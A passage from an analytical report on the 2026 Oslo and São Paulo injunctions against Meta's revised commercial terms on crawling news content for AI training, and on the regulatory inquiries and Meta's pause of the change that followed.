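The order does not establish that Meta abused a dominant position. It also does not decide whether the crawling clause would override robots.txt, whether Meta could use test credentials to get past a paywall, or whether AI training on news articles requires a licence. The court may have formed a view on some of these points, but a judge in the main action would have time to hear witnesses and economists and would not have to follow that view.

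### The 2023 data protection case

Meta had itself asked Oslo District Court for an injunction three years earlier. In July 2023 Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, temporarily banned some behavioural advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Behavioural advertising selects ads for people based on what they have done online. According to JURIST's *Norway court upholds ban on Meta Platforms’ behavioral marketing* (2023), the ban applied when Meta relied on Article 6(1)(b) or (f) of the GDPR to use personal data. Point (b) covers data a company needs to perform a contract, and point (f) covers data it has a legitimate interest in using. Meta could still have shown such ads to people who had validly consented.

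Datatilsynet backed the ban with a fine of one million kroner a day, and Meta asked the court to suspend it. The court refused on 6 September 2023. The court saw no reason to set aside Datatilsynet's judgment, according to *Norway's court upholds data regulator's fine on Meta* (2023), a report in The Star from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

Both headlines use the word "upholds", which slightly overstates the ruling. To reject Meta's request for an injunction, the court only had to find that Meta had not met the conditions for one. It did not have to make a final ruling that the ban was lawful. The 2026 order is likewise not a final ruling that the revised terms are unlawful.

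Meta's two losses are little evidence of the court's attitude to the company. In 2023 Meta was the applicant, so it had to meet the conditions that the publishers had to meet in 2026. Much of the harm it could point to was also financial, which money can usually make up for later. The publishers feared losing control of their archives, which is harder to restore.

In 2023, the court could also rely on a specialist authority that had already investigated Meta's advertising and given its reasons, and the judges had several weeks to consider whether that authority was wrong. No Norwegian authority had ruled on the revised terms when the publishers went to court. If the court found their claim probable, it had to form its own view of Meta's market power and whether the crawling clause was fair, apparently in about two days.

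## What has happened since the order?

Nothing seems to have happened in the court case since 28 October. As of early December 2026, there are no public reports that Meta has asked Oslo District Court for a hearing or appealed, that either side has started the main action, or that they have settled. The Norwegian media are parties to the dispute and have covered it closely, so they would probably have reported a main action or a settlement. A request for a hearing is a smaller event and could have gone unreported.

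Meta has backed down outside court. On the day of the order, it promised to consult publishers before changing its terms, and on 5 November it paused the change in every country.

### Which steps remain open in Oslo?

If the court decided without an oral hearing, Meta can still demand one. At that hearing, it would have an argument it lacked in October, because the revised terms no longer have a starting date.

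Meta's deadline to appeal may have passed. Under the Dispute Act, a party normally has one month from formal notice of a decision to appeal. If Meta received the order on 28 October, the deadline was in late November, but it could have been later if the court had to notify the company in Ireland. The lack of any mention of an appeal in early December is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that Meta has let the order stand.

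Neither side has much reason to hurry with the main lawsuit. The publishers already have the delay they asked for, and they lose nothing by waiting unless the court set a deadline for suing. In that lawsuit, Meta would have to publicly defend terms it may never use.

The pause could also make the main action harder to bring. Norwegian courts decide a claim only if the claimant has a genuine need to have it settled. If Meta abandoned the crawling paragraph for good, a judge might decline to rule on whether it had been lawful. As long as Meta describes the change only as paused, the publishers can argue that they still need a ruling.

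The consultation that Meta has promised could lead to a settlement. EconoTimes noted on 28 October that Meta had not named the groups it would consult, so it is unclear whether MBL will be able to present its three demands there.

### Did Meta back down before or after the court ruled?

Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, announced the consultation on X on 28 October, the day of the order. He wrote that it could extend beyond 20 November, "in which case we'd delay implementation of the updated terms". This promise was conditional, so Meta could have kept to its date if the talks had finished early.

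X gives each post a number that encodes its publication time, and the number in the link Tameez provides corresponds to 16:47 in Oslo. ABC Nyheter published NTB's report of the order at 18:04, more than an hour later. Tameez also places the Norwegian injunction after Stone's promise.

Stone therefore very probably wrote before the public knew of the order, but he may have known about it himself. The hour of the court's decision is not public, and the parties often learn of a ruling before journalists do. If Meta's lawyers had the order by a quarter to five, Stone could have been trying to soften the coming news of Meta's defeat.

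He wrote after the publishers had gone to court, since NRK had reported their request on the morning of 27 October. Meta may have hoped that a promise to wait would make an injunction seem unnecessary, but there is no direct evidence of this, and a post on X would be an unusual way to inform a judge.

Much of the coverage treated the conditional promise as a firm postponement. *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 28 October for the indefinite delay. Hutchinson's article and the Associated Press (AP) report that ABC News carried both appeared on 2 November, but neither describes a new decision by Meta that day.

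Meta made its first unconditional statement on Thursday 5 November, when it wrote in a notice on its help pages for businesses that the updates "are now paused and will not take effect on November 20, 2026". The notice covers the Commercial Terms, the Product Catalog Terms, the Self-Serve Ad Terms and the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms. Meta also took down the preview of the revised terms.

Meta added that its existing terms remain in effect, which includes the crawling rules that advertisers had already accepted.

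Meta has not withdrawn the revised terms. In the notice, Meta says it will give an update when it has "more to share", so it could still introduce the same text or a narrower one, or drop the change. Hutchinson thinks Meta may have to abandon the new terms to avoid more scrutiny, but Meta could also return with a clause limited to online shops.

### Regulators and politicians

The Norwegian publishers were far from alone in pressing Meta. The table sets the main events beside what Meta did.

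| Date in 2026 | Pressure on Meta | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 October | Nieman Lab reports the legal experts' warnings | Removes the word "train" and narrows the permitted uses |
| 21–23 October | British politicians and publishers in several countries protest; the European Commission receives a competition complaint; the UK authority contacts Meta | Moves the start to 20 November |
| 27–28 October | A US senator objects; ten Norwegian media organizations go to court and win | Promises full consultation |
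| 30 October | The UK authority opens a formal investigation | Welcomes the chance to explain itself |
| 3 November | A court in São Paulo grants an injunction | No separate response reported |
| 5 November | | Pauses the change and removes the preview |

The UK competition authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), linked Meta's first delay to its own "active engagement" with the company when it announced its investigation (CMA, 2026). If so, the CMA had helped to move the date before anyone in Norway went to court. The CMA has an interest in presenting its work as effective, but its account is plausible because a UK minister also told the House of Lords that the CMA was dealing directly with Meta.

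The investigation resembles the Norwegian case. The CMA will assess whether Meta dominates a market in the UK and, if it does, whether its terms abuse that dominance. The CMA is concerned that Meta may be imposing unfair trading conditions on thousands of British businesses that need its services to reach customers. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, and the Movement for an Open Web, which campaigns against the power of large platforms, had raised concerns with the CMA.

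Meta faces a greater financial risk in Britain than it has so far faced in Oslo. *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company could be fined up to 10%, which British law calculates on worldwide turnover. The CMA can also impose interim measures while it investigates, much as a court can grant an injunction.

The British investigation covers Meta's existing terms as well as the revisions, according to the CMA's case page, *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026). Dropping the revised terms would therefore not by itself make the investigation irrelevant. Sweden's competition authority, by contrast, closed its inquiry on 10 November because Meta had paused the change.

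The CMA plans to gather information until January 2027. It can then close the case or, if it provisionally finds an infringement, send Meta a statement of objections. Meta may reply before any final decision. When the case opened, a Meta spokesperson welcomed "the opportunity to explain our approach" (Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*).

In a separate inquiry, the CMA is also asking about Meta One, the subscription behind the two-link monthly quota that the Norwegian magazine Bedre gardsdrift encountered in October. Britain's Federation of Small Businesses worries about the effect on small companies that post links without paying. The CMA has not decided whether to take formal action. The inquiry matters to publishers because a business that has to pay to post links depends on Meta's terms in another way.

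According to EconoTimes, the UK minister described the complaint that the European Commission received on 22 October as a formal competition complaint. The Commission was due to assess it. European publishers also raised the Digital Markets Act with the Commission, but it does not seem to have announced a case under that act. The Culled Criterion's *Meta's One-Month Pause Does Not Resolve the Publisher Bargain* (2026) refers to scrutiny under the act, but the site describes its staff as AI-assisted, and this reference is not enough to conclude that the Commission had begun formal proceedings.

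In the United States, senators from both parties objected. Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, called the terms "a gross abuse of Meta's power", and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, also wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking him to withdraw them. A senator's letter cannot block the terms, but Meta has many other interests in Congress and would not want to unite the parties against it.

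### A second injunction, in Brazil

Six days after the Oslo order, Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a judge in São Paulo, granted three Brazilian associations a similar injunction. They represent newspapers (ANJ), radio and television stations (ABERT) and magazines (ANER). The fullest account is Gama's (2026) *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização*, which ANJ published on its website. *Justiça brasileira proíbe Meta de utilizar conteúdos da imprensa para treinar IA* (2026), by the Portuguese public broadcaster RTP, confirms the central point, that Meta may not collect content from the associations' outlets to train AI models.

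| | Oslo, 28 October | São Paulo, 3 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Ten media organizations | Three media associations |
| Legal ground | Competition law | Signs of copyright infringement and contractual abuse |
| The revised terms | Meta may not introduce the change | The judge suspended part of them |
| Collecting articles | Outside the order | Forbidden without authorisation |
| Accounts of publishers that refuse | Outside the order | Meta must keep them fully working |
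| Fine for breach | None reported | 1 million reais a day, up to 100 million |

The Brazilian order gives publishers considerably more than the Norwegian one. The Oslo court preserved the old contract, while Dezem also restricted what Meta may do with the articles, regardless of the contract. He barred Meta from blocking, restricting or otherwise penalizing publishers for refusing the terms, a protection close to one of MBL's three demands.

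The order forbids collection without authorisation, but Meta could claim that a newspaper authorised some crawling when it accepted the existing advertising terms. The newspaper would answer that permission to check an advertised page does not cover training AI on its archive. Meta would reach the maximum fine after 100 days of breach, although Brazilian judges can change such fines if they prove too weak.

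The legal grounds partly explain the difference. Unlike the competition claim in Oslo, a copyright claim requires no market definition or proof of dominance, and it leads naturally to an order against copying. Dezem found only indications of infringement, and his decision, like the one in Oslo, lasts until a final judgment.

ANJ calls the injunction the first in the world won by a coalition of media associations against the new terms. This is compatible with MBL's claim to have been first, because the Norwegian applicants were media organizations, not associations. Gama's article mentions the earlier Oslo order but does not report that Dezem relied on it. A Brazilian judge applying copyright and contract law would have had little need to do so.

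There seem to be no other court cases against the revised terms. AP had found no American lawsuits by 2 November, although the Association of American Publishers had called on Meta to drop the terms. Publishers elsewhere mostly turned to regulators, which costs less and spares them the risk of paying Meta's legal expenses.

Since 5 November, it has also become harder to seek the same kind of injunction. Both courts acted while Meta's official starting date was still 20 November. A publisher suing now would have no such date to show urgency.

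### How far did the order cause the retreat?

Meta has not named the court as a reason for pausing the changes. Stone wrote that the company had heard publishers' feedback and was committed to "getting this right". A spokesperson gave Nieman Lab nearly the same explanation on 5 November, saying that Meta was pausing the changes while it talked to those affected. Companies seldom volunteer that a judge or regulator forced them to act, so these statements are weak evidence about whether the order led to the pause.

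The scope of the pause suggests that the order was not its main cause. The order could at most have required Meta to stop the change in Norway, a country of fewer than six million people, yet Meta paused it everywhere. Excluding Norwegian accounts would have been inconvenient, but Meta could have done it and kept its timetable elsewhere. Something other than the duty to obey a Norwegian court must explain the pause outside Norway.

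Meta would quite likely have offered to consult the industry that week even if no one had sued in Oslo. It had edited the terms and moved the date before the publishers went to court, and its promise to consult came before NTB reported the ruling. By then it was also dealing with the CMA, a complaint in Brussels and protests from several countries.

The order could still have contributed to Meta's unconditional pause on 5 November. In the eight days after its conditional promise, Meta learned that two courts had ruled against it and that the CMA had opened a formal case. Introducing the revised terms on 20 November would have meant using one contract in Norway, another in Brazil and a third in most other countries, while explaining to the CMA why the third was fair. The effect of the Norwegian order cannot be separated from that of the other two events, and the British investigation was probably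 the most serious for Meta.

Local accounts of Meta's pause tend to credit the nearest cause. Jornal de Brasília's *Meta suspende novos termos comerciais após críticas da imprensa global* (2026) places the pause after worldwide criticism and the defeat in Brazil. Trampe presents Meta as giving way to the Oslo ruling, and the CMA mentions its own talks with the company. All three can be partly right, but none shows what would have happened without the event it emphasises.

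Everywhere except Norway and Brazil, Meta can end the pause by announcing a new date. In Norway, it would first have to get the injunction lifted, win the main action or reach an agreement with the publishers. The order would therefore be most useful if Meta brought back much the same terms after a short consultation.

### How did others react?

MBL's chair, Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, told AP that the court had agreed that Meta "holds a dominant position in the relevant market" and that the new terms were unreasonable. Her account is the most specific public description of the court's view of the competition claim, and it suggests that the judge found the claim probable and did not rely only on the danger in delay.

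Vindfeld speaks for the winning side, and she did not say which market the court meant. But her account of the result is probably right, because Meta also has the order and could easily expose a false description. If so, the publishers have gained more than a delay, since one judge has provisionally accepted the two hardest parts of their case. A court that hears economists and Meta's full defence may still disagree.

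The same AP report puts the number of companies behind the request at 180, but NRK and MBL list ten applicants. The larger figure may count MBL's members or the many newspapers the applicants own. MBL's member newspapers account for about 97% of Norwegian newspaper circulation, so the request had broad industry support even though few organizations were formally parties.

MBL was not satisfied with Meta's postponement and called the company's assurances insufficient. Its chief executive, Randi S. Øgrey, repeated the three demands. This response is reasonable because a promise of consultation obliges Meta to listen but not to change anything. Øgrey also said that weakening the finances of independent media puts the democratic public sphere at risk, which is a much broader claim than the court had to consider.

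In Sweden, the newspaper publishers' association, Tidningsutgivarna (TU), called the order very welcome. TU and the Swedish Union of Journalists had together asked the competition authority and the government to clarify quickly whether the terms complied with Swedish and EU law, according to Dagens PS. Since the authority closed its inquiry without answering that question, Swedish publishers depend for now on Meta's pause.

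The Movement for an Open Web called the pause and the British investigation a "significant win". Tim Cowen, who speaks for the group, warned that technology companies would keep trying such things unless regulators quickly made it very clear that they were unacceptable. The European Publishers Council, which had found the first delay inadequate, was also considering its next steps, according to Hutchinson.

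Trampe gave the most sceptical Norwegian assessment, in a column for the technology site Digi on 31 October. He compared Meta's power over the press to a stranglehold that the order had loosened by about a millimetre. But he praised the publishers, who in his view had shown that Norwegian courts can deal with the technology giants at an early stage and that the industry could act together after years of submission.

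Trampe's estimate of the order's effect seems about right, because the injunction only keeps what he considers a bad deal from getting worse and leaves the publishers as reliant on Meta as before.

Trampe advises publishers to go to Oslo District Court every time Meta tries something similar. The October case makes this more attractive, since the applicants won within days and the court awarded them costs. But they had a written change, a fixed date and a harm that would be hard to undo. A gradual change in how Facebook ranks news would offer none of these, and publishers might not notice it until their traffic had fallen. They would also risk having to compensate Meta if an injunction turned out to be unfounded.

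He also wants the authorities to support the industry in its competition for readers, and he asks whether Norwegian politicians and judges should have more power to regulate the platforms than EU rules would give them. The Oslo order offers some support for national action, because the court acted before the European Commission had announced any decision. But Meta's worldwide pause came only after authorities in several countries got involved, which is a good reason for Norway to keep working with them.
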